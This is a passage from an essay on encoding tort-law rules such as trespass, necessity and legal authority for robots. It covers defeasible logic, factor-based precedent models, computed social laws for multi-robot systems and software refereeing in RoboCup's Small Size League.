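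A's owner has a reason to submit only the shorter record, because it favours A. A contest could require the record to go back to the last moment when the robots were not in contact and neither was in the other's zone without permission. If it didn't go back that far, the referee would return no finding. Signed messages that refer to one another would help expose a missing warning. The starting point would still be a convention, and the decisive event may have come earlier.

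### Necessity

One such event is an emergency. Ploof claimed that in November 1904 he was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a storm caught them. He said he tied his boat to Putnam's private dock, but Putnam's servant untied it, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking the boat and injuring the family. The Supreme Court of Vermont held that necessity could justify using the dock and that Putnam could be liable for what his servant did. The court was ruling on whether the claim was legally valid, before anyone had proved these facts.

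Suppose that, in the robots' log example, a reversing forklift was about to crush A just before A drove into B's zone, and that the zone was the only open space. A's entry would then be lawful. If B had pushed A out while the forklift was still there, B would have been in the position of Putnam's servant, and A could have defended itself. But necessity lasts only as long as the danger, so if the forklift had gone by the time B sent its warning, A had eight seconds to leave safely and B's push was probably lawful. A referee would need to know the forklift's movements as well as those of the two robots.

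A program would also need information about what else A could have done. Putnam argued that Ploof should have had to allege that he couldn't have moored just as safely to anything natural nearby. The court left that question to be decided on the evidence. The program could search the map for other spaces A might have reached, and a robot could record the alternatives its software considered. Somebody would still have to decide whether a space with, say, a 5% risk of collision was safe enough that A should have used it.

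A robot that damages property out of necessity may still have to pay for it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing ropes as they broke, and the waves threw it against the dock all night. The Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that this was prudent seamanship but held that the shipowner had to pay $500 for the damage, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. If the ship had broken loose without negligence and hit another dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing.

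Two judges dissented because they regarded the damage as an unavoidable accident and did not see why replacing the ropes should make the owner liable. The majority's distinction is easier to encode than to justify, because a motor log can show whether a robot held its position or was carried along.

The case also means that a referee needs to report both whether an act was lawful and whether anyone owes compensation for it. A robot that shelters in a neighbour's bay and dents the charger has done nothing wrong but should pay for the dent. The duty to pay has exceptions. In Mouse's Case, an old English decision cited in Ploof, a passenger on a barge threw another man's casket into the Thames during a storm to save everyone on board, and did not have to pay. If the ferryman had overloaded the barge, the casket's owner could claim against him, but if the storm alone caused the danger, the owner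 bore the loss. The Minnesota judges distinguished cases in which the destroyed property was itself part of the danger, as a heavy casket is on a barge that may sink.

### Legal authority

Szabo thought legal authorisation was the most interesting of his three defences, because enforcement depends on it. A robot acting as a police officer commits a trespass when it seizes another robot's property as a penalty, unless somebody has authorised the seizure. In the 2007 essay, he wrote that a political system is worthless if it cannot distinguish an arrest from a kidnapping.

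The essay sets out a procedure that a contest could adopt. When somebody may have initiated force, the authorities first gather evidence without using force. Once they have probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that it happened, they may seize the people, valuables and evidence involved. A trial must then meet a higher standard of proof to establish what happened. A program could enforce this order, for example by blocking any seizure until a court had signed a finding of probable cause, but it could not easily determine whether the evidence justified that finding.

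Szabo also pointed out that courts use force against people who aren't accused of anything, such as witnesses who have to testify. If robot C saw A and B pushing each other, the referee may need C's log, which belongs to C. A contest can require every entrant to agree in advance to hand over logs and obey the referee. Legal authority then becomes a form of express consent and is almost as easy to check. Robots that meet on a public street usually have no such agreement.

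A recent American drone law shows how much a program could check about legal authority that the parties haven't agreed to. Taking control of somebody else's drone can be a federal crime, but the SAFER SKIES Act, signed in December 2025, allows trained state and local police to do it. Federal agencies have had similar powers since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*.

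Many of the conditions on legal authority can be encoded in software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes one certificate for detecting drones and warning their operators, and another for disabling or destroying the drones. The police may use only technologies on an approved list. The U.S. Senate's bill version of the *SAFER SKIES Act* (2025) also requires them to report the time, place and method within 48 hours of stopping a drone. But the bill allows them to act only when "necessary to mitigate a credible threat". No certificate can establish that, and Szabo's definition of assault has the same gap.

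Wilkinson (2026) reported in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* that the approved methods of stopping drones were still limited in December 2026. There is also a dispute about who can authorise one of these methods, jamming a drone's radio link, which may break a federal ban on interfering with licensed radio communications. In July, staff at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, ruled that police acting under the new law could be immune from that ban. In August, CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the commission to reconsider, arguing that it could not grant an exemption that Congress had declined to include. A police robot could verify the commission's digital signature on an order in a fraction of a second, but the signature would not show whether the commission had the power to issue the order.

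## How can exceptions and precedents be written as a program?

Trespass to land is a general rule with exceptions, some of which have their own exceptions. A robot may not enter another robot's bay unless it has permission, and expired permission doesn't count. If a programmer wrote this as nested if-statements, each new exception would mean reworking them, and a mistake in one branch could change the verdict in another. Two techniques from AI and law suit the job better. Defeasible logic handles exceptions that are already written down, while factor-based reasoning handles those that judges or referees add as they decide cases.

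### Defeasible logic

In defeasible logic, a general rule holds until a stronger exception applies. The programmer writes each rule separately, then states which rules beat which. The bay needs three rules:

| Rule | If | Then | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A robot enters the bay | The entry is unlawful | – |
| R2 | The owner gave it permission | The entry is lawful | R1 |
| R3 | The permission has expired | The entry is unlawful | R2 |

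If a robot has no permission, only R1 applies, and the entry is unlawful. If it has a current permission, R2 overrides R1, and the entry is lawful. If the permission has expired, R3 overrides R2, and the entry is unlawful again.

Suppose the contest organisers want to give a robot time to leave if its permission runs out while it is inside. Without changing the first three rules, they can add a fourth that makes the robot's presence lawful while it heads for the nearest exit, and rank it above R1 and R3. The logic doesn't resolve conflicts between unranked rules, so if the organisers forget to rank the new rule against R3, the program reaches no conclusion, which is safer for a referee than guessing.

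The logic also has strict rules, which allow no exceptions ("a motorbike is a vehicle"), and defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never support one. A defeater could produce the "no finding" result when a position signal is too poor to rely on.

This structure matches the way lawyers divide a claim. R1 states the prima facie case, and R2 is a defence. The structure also settles who loses when evidence is missing, since a rule applies only if the program can establish its condition. Under the rules above, a visitor with no record of permission loses, but if the visitor produces a record, the owner needs evidence that the permission expired. If the programmer dropped R3 and changed R2 to require a *current* permission, the visitor would also have to prove that the permission had not expired. The two versions give the same verdict whenever the record is complete, so ordinary testing might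 not reveal the difference.

Speed should not be a problem. In 2001 the computer scientist Michael Maher proved that computing time for the basic form of the logic grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.

### Queensland's overtaking rules

Traffic law has many exceptions, and self-driving cars have to obey it. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues encoded Queensland's overtaking rules by hand in a paper published in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*. Under rule 140, drivers must not overtake unless they have a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. One encoded rule forbids overtaking, and another permits it if both conditions are met and overrides the first.

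Rule 141 forbids overtaking a vehicle on its left, and the team wrote seven exceptions to it. One appears to contain a mistake. In Queensland, a driver may pass a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe to do so, but the encoded exception also requires a marked lane, probably because the team reused a condition from the exception for multi-lane roads. A driver who safely passed a broken-down van on the left on an unmarked street would therefore obey the law but break the encoded rule. Such mistakes are easy to find because each exception has its own line, which anyone can compare with the legal text.

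The logic can express exceptions introduced by "unless", but it treats "can safely overtake" as a fact that is either true or false. Another part of the software has to determine which by comparing measurements with a threshold.

The team tested the program on 40 overtaking manoeuvres, 16 of them clearly legal or illegal and 24 deliberately close to a threshold, and asked ordinary drivers and experts to judge the same manoeuvres. On average, people agreed with the program 84% of the time in the clear cases and 59% in the borderline ones, where chance would give 50%. Bhuiyan and colleagues regard the lower figure as a sign that these cases really were borderline, which is plausible, but badly placed thresholds could also have produced it. The 84% is hard to interpret too, because when a driver and the program disagree, either could be wrong about the law, and the team accepts that only the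 courts can give an authoritative answer.

Another paper in the same volume suggests a way to handle vague words. German law says drivers must "generally" keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center wrote two exact definitions of "generally". The broad definition covers any two vehicles that are not in a convoy, and the narrow one adds a speed above 10 metres per second. The rule certainly applies to cases that meet the narrow definition and certainly doesn't apply to cases that fail the broad one. Slow traffic outside a convoy meets only the broad definition, so a program could refer it to a person. A contest could treat "forceful" in the same way, with a lower limit below which no crossing is forceful and an upper limit above which every crossing is.

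### The Highway Code in a simulator

*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) applies encoded traffic rules to simulated vehicles. The rules, numbers 170 to 183 of the UK Highway Code, cover junctions and are written in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can translate into Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from facts and rules. (Robert Kowalski, who leads the Logical English project, helped turn the British Nationality Act into a logic program in 1986.) The vehicles run in NetLogo, a simulator for large numbers of independent agents, and query the Prolog rules to determine whether they may enter a junction.

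The system separates detecting a possible violation from judging it. Monitors, which stand in for roadside cameras, record only what is visible from outside, such as a vehicle's speed and the colour of the light. If a vehicle has a red light and hasn't stopped, the monitor records a "potential violation", which is close to a prima facie case. A second component, the validator, then checks whether the rules allowed that vehicle to go. If an ordinary car ran the light, the violation is punishable, but an ambulance has an excuse.

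The car and ambulance example is good evidence that software can pass a case from a readable rule to a monitor and then to a judge, but not that the judge's verdicts would usually be right. The simulated world has only three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. Sartor and colleagues don't report how many verdicts were correct, and they assume that every sensor reading is right, so position errors never arise. The monitor's published rule also has no condition about where the vehicle is, so it would flag a car that was still braking towards the line, unless the monitor covered only the junction itself.

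The Highway Code also contains vague terms. At a stop sign, rule 171 requires a driver to stop behind the line and then wait for a "safe gap" in the traffic. A camera can check whether the driver stopped, but someone has to define what counts as a safe gap. Much of the Code is advice to good drivers, such as to take extra care, and Sartor and colleagues accept that a program may need additional common-sense rules to apply it.

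### Past cases as sets of factors

In defeasible logic, somebody has to write the exceptions in advance, but common-law judges often recognise an exception only when an unexpected case arrives. A program that follows precedent has to infer what judges' earlier decisions imply for the next case.

Some of the first attempts to write legal rules as programs concerned torts. In his 1975 doctoral thesis at MIT, Jeffrey Meldman designed a program to analyse assault and battery. It would compare a description of an incident with the elements of each tort and with earlier cases. If the facts didn't match exactly, it would look for a broader category that covered both sets of facts. In the early 1980s, Donald Waterman and Mark Peterson of the RAND Corporation encoded product liability rules to estimate what a claim was worth. FINDER, an Australian program from later that decade, compared disputes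 over lost property with a few leading cases. All these programs relied on a person to describe the facts, but in a robot contest sensors could supply many of them.

The most influential design came from American trade-secret law. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley described a program called HYPO in 1987, and Ashley and Vincent Aleven developed a successor, CATO, during the 1990s. CATO describes a dispute by its factors, which are typical fact patterns that favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26. Thirteen favour the company that says someone misused its secret (for example, the defendant used deception to get it), and thirteen favour the defendant (for example, the company took no security measures).

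Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* explains that the programs HYPO and CATO argue by comparing cases. In CATO, one side cites a past case that had the outcome it wants and that shares at least one factor in its favor with the new dispute. The other side can cite a case with the opposite outcome, or distinguish the first case by pointing to a difference that matters. Both programs produce the arguments a good lawyer might make, but they don't pick a winner, which a referee has to do.

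The philosopher John Horty developed a model of when past decisions settle a new case. He set it out with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012), and at book length in Horty (2025). The model represents a case by the factors present, the outcome, and the reason, which is the set of the winning side's factors that the court relied on. The decision ranks that reason above all the losing side's factors in the case put together. Later courts may weigh new factors as they like, but they may not contradict that ranking.

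Prakken shows that, as long as the past cases don't conflict, this comes down to a simple check. Call the court's reason R and the losing side's factors L. In a new case, call the factors for the side that won last time W′ and those for the side that lost L′. That side must win again if

R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L.

In words, everything the earlier court relied on is present again, and the side that lost has nothing new to offer.

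### A worked example

Suppose a robot forced its way across a marked boundary but stayed only briefly. The referee found for the owner, relying on the marked boundary and the forceful crossing. R therefore contains those two factors, and L contains only the brief stay. Three new cases then come up:

| New case | Owner's factors | Intruder's factors | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner had given an earlier warning | Marked boundary, forceful crossing, earlier warning | Brief stay | Owner only |
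| Another robot pushed the intruder | Marked boundary, forceful crossing | Brief stay, pushed by another robot | Either |
| The intruder crossed gently | Marked boundary | Brief stay | Either |

The owner must win the case with the warning. The first referee ranked a marked boundary and a forceful crossing together above a brief stay, and a warning can only strengthen the owner's case. Finding for the intruder would contradict that ruling, because the referee would have to rank the brief stay above the boundary, the force and the warning combined.

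In the case with the push, the referee may still find for the owner, but may also distinguish the earlier decision because no referee has weighed a push before. If the referee distinguishes it, the push must be part of the reason for the new decision, since the same two factors have already outweighed a brief stay. Mullins (2026) makes the same point in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, using the example of an airline that lawfully refused to carry a passenger's pet crocodile because it was a safety or hygiene risk. A later passenger with a dog may win because the dog is an assistance animal, but not merely because it is on a leash or in a cage, since the crocodile was too.

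If the referee finds for the intruder because of the push alone, that decision also becomes a precedent. The next robot that is pushed over a marked boundary must win, even if it didn't leave quickly, unless there is a new fact in the owner's favor, such as a warning.

A referee's stated reason affects later cases, as does the outcome. The gentle crossing is open only because the first referee relied partly on force. If the referee had relied on the marked boundary alone, the owner would have to win that case too. A later referee might try to avoid that result by treating force as essential to the first decision, although the first referee had not relied on it. Mullins calls this "restrictive reinterpretation" and shows that, without limits, it would leave the stated reasons with no binding effect of their own, so that only the facts and outcomes of past cases would count. He would treat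 it as a limited way of overruling a precedent, so a contest might reserve it for an appeal panel.

Human courts would treat two of these factors differently. A brief stay is no defence to trespass to land, so the example assumes that the organisers chose to count it. The push would defeat the claim outright, just as a man is not liable for trespass if others carry him over a fence. A fact that always decides the case should be written as a rule, while factors are more useful where judges weigh circumstances, such as whether a second tap on the shoulder was acceptable.

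### Who chooses the factors?

Legal experts drew up CATO's list of factors by studying trade-secret cases. In a robot contest, the organisers would have to write the list, and their choices would limit what anyone could argue. If the list has no factor for an out-of-date map, a robot that relied on one can't raise that in its defence, even if a human referee might have been sympathetic.

Language models can suggest a list of factors. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024) gave models court opinions and had them propose factors and definitions, with a little human help. The resulting factors predicted outcomes moderately well, but less well than expert-defined factors. Robots have no body of past court opinions to start from, so their first list would have to come from human cases or guesswork.

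Factors are also all-or-nothing, but "brief" and "forceful" are matters of degree. HYPO used dimensions, which can take a range of values. Prakken points out that it is often hard to tell which side a value favours, and he proposes a version in which the programmer only has to specify which direction of change helps which side, without defining "brief". This suits sensors very well. If an owner won when the intruder pushed with 40 newtons of force and stayed for three seconds, the owner must also win at 50 newtons and five seconds, other things being equal. At 60 newtons and one second, the precedent does not decide the case, because the greater force helps the owner and the shorter stay helps the intruder.

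The organisers also have to decide what a missing factor means. The lack of a warning, for example, could count in the intruder's favour or merely fail to help the owner. Horty suggested settling this separately for each factor. For robots, it also matters whether the log is complete.

### When precedents conflict

Prakken's check assumes that past decisions are consistent, but real decisions often conflict. Suppose a second referee overlooks the first decision and finds for an intruder who stayed briefly, despite a marked boundary, a forceful crossing and a warning. The two decisions then rank the same factors in opposite ways.

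In *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, Canavotto studies a rule Horty suggested for when past cases conflict: a new decision must not add any conflict that those cases don't already contain. She proves that a court can always follow this rule and never faces two contradictory duties under it. The rule is also practical to compute. With 13 factors on each side, checking every possible combination would take about 67 million comparisons, but her shortcut needs at most 1,500 if there are 500 past decisions for each side.

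However, if the case with the warning came up again, her rule would allow either verdict, because each repeats a ranking that is already on record. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, would look beyond the facts to the court and the date. Their example uses four trade-secret factors:

| Case | For the company | For the defendant | Winner |
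|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took security measures | Product could be reverse-engineered; company told outsiders | Company |
| 2 | Took security measures; defendant used deception | Product could be reverse-engineered | Defendant |
| 3 | Took security measures; defendant used deception | Product could be reverse-engineered; company told outsiders | Undecided |

Case 3 is at least as strong for the company as Case 1, which the company won, and at least as strong for the defendant as Case 2, which the defendant won, so the two precedents conflict. Di Florio and colleagues start from the common-law principle that the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail. They first discard decisions that don't bind the court hearing the case, such as those of the English County Courts, and then those that a later court has overruled. Their paper develops a logic but includes no program or experiment.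 A contest could apply the principle by also recording each decision's date and the level of the referee who made it. That would resolve the conflict, but wrongly if the more recent decision was the careless one.

### Can language models find the factors?

In a robot contest, sensors and signed messages could supply factors such as a marked boundary or an earlier warning. Using human precedents requires finding the factors in written judgments. This used to take experts a lot of time, but language models now help. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 labelled sentences in opinions about drug searches of stopped cars, and experts then checked the labels. The experts worked faster with no loss of quality, and they did not rely on the model completely. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) cites 2024 work in which GPT-4o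 and LLaMA accurately identified factors in opinions on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts police searches.

Zhang and Ashley's results look even better, but on easier material. They had one model write thousands of passages about trade secrets and other models label them with CATO's factors. A human who checked 220 of the passages without seeing the labels agreed with the models on 217. But the passages were only two to four sentences long, and the researchers had already discarded any in which the models failed to confirm the intended factor. Real judgments are much longer, and the parties often dispute the facts.

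Zhang and Ashley also used a simple classifier to read the internal activity of three small models, and it could tell almost perfectly whether a passage contained a given factor. A classifier that only counted words and pairs of words could do the same, so the result doesn't show that the models represent the legal idea behind the wording. In one model, the best single internal signal for "could be reverse-engineered" was also the best one for "was reverse-engineered". A referee that confused those two might also confuse a robot that could have sent a warning with one that did.

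Models have had more trouble reasoning with factors than finding them. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of invented cases, with four factors listed for each case. All the models found every difference that might distinguish the cases, but they did worse at picking out the differences that no other fact could make up for. For example, a precedent in which a robot crossed forcefully may still be a good match for a case in which a robot crossed gently but ignored a warning, because both the force and the ignored warning suggest deliberate entry. The five models that reasoned step by step found exactly the right set of differences between 11% and 34% of the time, and the sixth never did.

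Those models date from mid-2025, and current ones would probably do better. But Zhang and colleagues produced the correct answers with a short conventional program that applied the definitions and gave the same answer every time. A contest could also use ordinary code to compare the cases, after a language model proposes the factors in a written decision and a person checks them.

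## Are inherited legal rules better than rules designed for machines?

The traffic rules and trade-secret factors in these programs came from human law. A contest organiser could instead ignore human law and compute a set of rules for the robots. Szabo gave two reasons for starting with the common law. In *Robot law*, he wrote that actual disputes had tested and gradually changed its rules. In his 2007 essay on force, he added that nobody could deduce its content from a few principles.

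Szabo explained the second reason with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces something. A short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the full list can print the results of a million coin tosses. He thought the law, like an animal's genetic code, was too irregular to compress into a few simple rules.

Szabo's argument from Kolmogorov complexity is an analogy, since he didn't estimate the complexity of the law and no algorithm can compute it for an arbitrary text. It is still a good reason to distrust slogans, because nobody who knew only that the law forbids initiating force or fraud could work out that a shipowner must pay for damaging a dock in a storm. But the analogy doesn't show that the law's detail is worth keeping, since a list of coin tosses is also impossible to compress and is useless. It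 also counts against Szabo's own scheme, which reduces the common law to four torts and three defences. A robot that follows them inherits the law's broad categories but very little of its tested detail.

### Does litigation improve the law?

Economists call a rule efficient if it leads people to act in ways that produce the greatest total benefit, after costs, for everyone affected. The theory that disputes could make rules more efficient began with separate 1977 articles by Paul Rubin and George Priest, according to *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010). Rubin and Priest argued that people are more likely to challenge inefficient rules in court, so litigation tends to remove those rules even if judges aren't trying to be efficient.

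Suppose a rule costs one group $100 and saves another $40. The first group would spend up to $100 to get rid of it, while the second would spend only up to $40 to keep it. If the figures were reversed, the rule would attract fewer challenges. Suppose also that people challenge the bad rule in 40% of the years it is in force and a good alternative in 10%, and that judges decide each challenge by tossing a coin. In the long run, the good rule will be in force 80% of the time.

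The result depends on the judges having no consistent bias. If they preferred the bad rule and chose it in 80% of challenges, the good rule would be in force only half the time. The result also depends on litigants caring about future cases, because someone who expects to be in court only once has little reason to spend money improving the law for others.

Two models by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer allow for biased judges but reach different conclusions, depending on how judges change the law. In *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), judges can distinguish a precedent, though doing so burdens them. Their biases distort the law, but judges with different views also make it more precise, and the biases tend to cancel out, so the law improves on average. In *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), judges replace old rules with new ones. This makes the rules unstable,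 and they rarely become efficient.

If the models are right, robot referees should usually add a condition to an earlier decision instead of discarding it. The models don't show how often real courts improve their rules, which is what Niblett and colleagues tried to measure.

### The economic loss rule

One of the rules studied stops people from suing in tort for purely financial losses. If a builder carelessly installs windows that let in rain, the owner can't sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, though they may be able to sue for breach of contract. If the rain ruins the owner's furniture, the owner can sue in tort for that damage.

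Niblett and colleagues read every state appeal decision they could find that applied this rule to construction between 1970 and 2005, which gave them 461 disputes. Construction changed little over the period and is similar across states, so an efficient rule should have been much the same everywhere. They recorded whether each court made an exception and, if so, whether it was one that most states accept, such as fraud, or an "idiosyncratic" one that other courts had rejected in similar cases. If the law was becoming efficient, at least the idiosyncratic exceptions should have gradually disappeared.

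For about 20 years, the law seemed to be settling, as exceptions of both kinds became less common. Around the early 1990s, courts began making more. Niblett and colleagues say that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had settled. The states also disagreed. California courts made an exception in 53% of their cases and New York courts in 16%. Colorado courts held that builders owed homeowners a duty in tort, but courts in neighbouring Utah held that they didn't. These findings are evidence against a theory that Posner, one of the paper's co-authors, had helped start when he argued in 1973 that judges had reasons of their own to make the law efficient.

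The evidence that states disagree is more convincing than the evidence that decisions relying on idiosyncratic exceptions became more common from 1995. There were only 57 such decisions, and their upward trend falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. A similar trend is significant at that level when the count also includes cases in which the court accepted such an exception but found that it didn't fit the facts.

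The economic loss rule is also an unusually hard test, because lawyers disagree about whether contract or tort should govern these disputes. Niblett and colleagues expect less controversial rules to settle faster. The rule that a good-faith mistake doesn't excuse a trespass to land has lasted since at least 1681, whereas the American Law Institute's members still disagree about offensive touching. Szabo's confidence in tested rules is therefore more reasonable for trespass to land than for offensive touching, although a rule can last for centuries without being efficient.

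The study found that courts made fewer idiosyncratic exceptions if they were in states with more of these cases or had already decided ten of them. This is encouraging for robots, because robots in a crowded arena could produce thousands of disputes in an afternoon, and their referees would gain experience quickly.

However, Szabo also predicted that better evidence would make serious lawsuits very rare, and Rubin and Priest's theory depends on lawsuits. The conflict is less serious because disputes about facts seldom set precedents. But if software decides every case automatically, somebody must still be able to argue that the rule itself is wrong. In robot football, people do this by revising the rules every year.

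### Computing a law for a group of robots

In the early 1990s, researchers at Stanford planned to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed separately. No single programmer could anticipate every encounter, and robots that negotiated each time they met would get little done. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) suggested giving the robots a few rules in advance, such as keeping to the right.

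A social law can be defined as a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action under certain conditions. The designer also lists the situations that robots may need to get into or out of, such as being at a particular workstation. A law is "useful" if a robot can always get from any of these situations to any other by following a lawful plan, whatever the other robots lawfully do. A ban on all movement would prevent collisions but would not be useful.

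Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out several laws by hand for robots on a square grid. The table shows three of them applied to a 100-by-100 grid.

| Law | What robots must sense | Guaranteed time to reach a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot snakes through all the squares in the same order | Nothing | About 10,000 steps |
| Every robot follows a large loop but chooses its own route on one leg | Nothing | 400 steps |
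| One-way lanes, priority at junctions and a special procedure near the goal | Robots in neighbouring squares | The time it would take alone, plus 200 steps and an allowance that matters less on larger grids |

The loop works because all the permitted routes on the free leg are equally long. Robots that start the leg at different times are always at different distances from its end, so they can't be on the same square.

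The law with one-way lanes is relevant to Szabo's argument because it began with human traffic rules, such as giving way to the right. Shoham and Tennenholtz found that simple versions of these rules soon caused deadlocks. Their solution included a special procedure for small areas of the grid, with fixed entry points, compulsory waits and forbidden squares. Their guarantees depend on this procedure, although they admit that it, unlike the rest of the law, has no basis in everyday experience.

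Computing a law automatically is much harder. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because one robot's plan may work only if the law bans an action that another plan needs.

The problem becomes manageable if the designer limits the number of possible moves in each situation, the number of situations robots need to travel between, and the length of their plans, and requires each plan to have a predictable course. If the designer drops any of the last three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again. Another way to make it manageable is to divide a robot's state into a few components, such as its location and arm position, each affected by only a few rules. Speed also matters less than it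 would for a referee, because the designer has to find a law only once unless the robots change.

In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) proposed choosing a useful law with as few constraints as possible, so that robots could adapt when their goals or abilities changed.

All this work assumed that robots would obey the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what would happen if some didn't, and Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that obeying could be irrational for robots with different designers, as in Szabo's contest. A social law specifies which side a robot should drive on, but not who pays if another robot ignores it.

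### Which robot is responsible?

Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, add a form of responsibility. In their model, all agents choose their actions simultaneously in a single round. The designer lists the prohibited outcomes, and a law is a set of banned actions. Shi and Naumov call a law useful if every prohibited outcome includes at least one banned action, so none can happen if everyone obeys.

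A "gap-free" law is less strict. It allows some prohibited outcomes to happen lawfully, but always leaves at least one agent responsible. An agent is responsible if it broke the law. If nobody did, the responsible agents are those that had a lawful action that would have prevented every prohibited outcome, as long as the others obeyed.

In one example, factories A, B and C must each dump waste in a river on one day out of every three. The fish die if all three choose the same day.

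| Banned actions | Useful? | Gap-free? |
|---|---|---|
| A on day 1, B on day 2, C on day 3 | Yes | Yes |
| A on day 1, B on day 2 | No | Yes |
| A on day 1 | No | Yes |
| None | No | No |

If only A is banned from dumping on day 1, B and C can each avoid disaster by choosing that day. If all three dump on day 2, B and C are therefore responsible, but A isn't, because A had no lawful choice that was certain to be safe. Yet all three did the same thing, and a court would probably want a better reason for excusing A than that the law had restricted it more.

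Shi and Naumov get their main results by translating the problem into graph theory. Each action becomes a point, and each prohibited outcome becomes an edge joining all the actions in it. A useful law is then a set of points that touches every edge, called a vertex cover. Checking one is easy, but finding the smallest is NP-hard. Given a useful law, a fast algorithm can find a useful law within it that bans at most *k* times as many actions as necessary, where *k* is the number of agents. They prove that guaranteeing any factor smaller than *k* is also NP-hard if the unproved Unique Games Conjecture is true. For gap-free laws, a fast algorithm can also guarantee a factor of *k*, but the corresponding hardness result applies to factors smaller than *k* − 1.

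These results are theorems rather than experimental findings. For two robots, the algorithm bans at most twice as many actions as necessary, which may be tolerable. For ten, it could ban ten times as many as necessary. The list of outcomes also grows quickly, since ten robots with five possible actions each have nearly 9.8 million combinations.

Another of their examples shows a problem with treating equals alike. Two players each choose heads or tails, and matching choices are prohibited. If the law must treat both players alike, it can prevent a match only by banning both heads and tails, which leaves them no permitted choice. Two robots at a narrow doorway have the same problem, because they crash if both go and get stuck if both wait. The law has to give them different roles, as traffic lights do. Robots could take turns having priority, which would treat them equally over time but not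 in any single encounter.

### Learning rules from collisions

Other researchers have software write the rules while the robots are running. Shi and Naumov call this run-time norm synthesis and cite work on it by Morales and colleagues from 2011 onwards. In a typical system, the software detects conflicts, looks at the situation just before each one, and bans an action that led to it. If two robots collide at a crossing, for example, the new rule might require a robot to stop when it sees another on its right. The software keeps the rule if collisions happen less often and drops it if robots that ignore it do just as well.

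This is closer to the common law than the other computed laws, because the rules come from actual conflicts. It also suits Szabo's idea of trying out new rules where nobody gets hurt. But the software learns only from the kinds of conflict its designers told it to count. If they told it to count only collisions, it won't learn from a robot that keeps blocking a charging point.

### Do the old reasons apply to machines?

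Some common-law rules exist because of human limitations. The judges in Basely v Clarkson, for example, thought nobody could know what the mower had intended. A robot that plans its route before it moves can keep an exact record of the plan. If the record is reliable, the judges' reason for ignoring intention would no longer apply, and a contest could treat planned and accidental crossings differently. This would be harder for a robot that runs on a language model, because the robot's stated plan may not explain its behaviour.

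The cost of going to court also affects how strict a rule is in practice. Hardly any landowner would sue over a harmless trespass to win a dollar. An automatic referee could process such claims at almost no cost, so a robot beside a busy corridor might earn a steady income from harmless trespasses. Contest organisers could prevent this by allowing claims only for trespasses that cause harm or by charging a fee for each claim.

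Reaction time matters most for assault. Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop. If it takes a full second to react, as a person might, it must detect an obstacle from 3 m away, or 1.5 seconds before contact. If it reacts in 50 milliseconds, it needs only 1.1 m, or 0.55 seconds. A two-second limit based on Stephens v Myers would therefore treat many safe approaches as threats. Faster electronics don't shorten the braking distance, though, so the limit should depend on the robot's speed and brakes.

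Szabo's definition of trespass depends on notice, and copying raises a problem with notice that doesn't arise for human trespassers. If an owner warns one robot to stay away, a thousand others that run the same software and share its records could all receive the warning within a second. The organisers would have to decide whether one warning is enough for them all. They might reasonably make an exception for a copy that was out of radio contact.

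The old cases would still be useful for testing newly designed rules. A designer who bans robots from entering a marked bay without permission, and tests the ban only in normal traffic, may not notice that it leaves a robot in the path of a reversing forklift. Anyone who had read *Ploof v. Putnam* would know to test the ban in an emergency as well.

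## What happens when software referees a contest between robots?

The closest working example of Szabo's contest is the Small Size League, a robot football league at RoboCup, an annual international robotics competition. The league has required software to help referee every match since 2018. Its organisers want to advance robotics, not test Szabo's idea, and they based their rules on football rather than tort law. But rival teams' robots share a small space and run into one another, and teams lose players because of what a program reports.

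Robohub's *An interview with Nicolai Ommer* (2025) describes the matches. Ommer sits on the league's executive committee. In the top division, two teams of up to 11 wheeled robots, each at most 18 cm wide, chase a golf ball around a carpet at up to 4 m/s. People may not steer the robots or enter any information during play, so the programmers take no part in it, as Szabo wanted. One computer beside the field controls each team's robots, so the peers are the two teams, not the individual robots. The robots own no property or territory and make no contracts.

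### Who watches and who decides?

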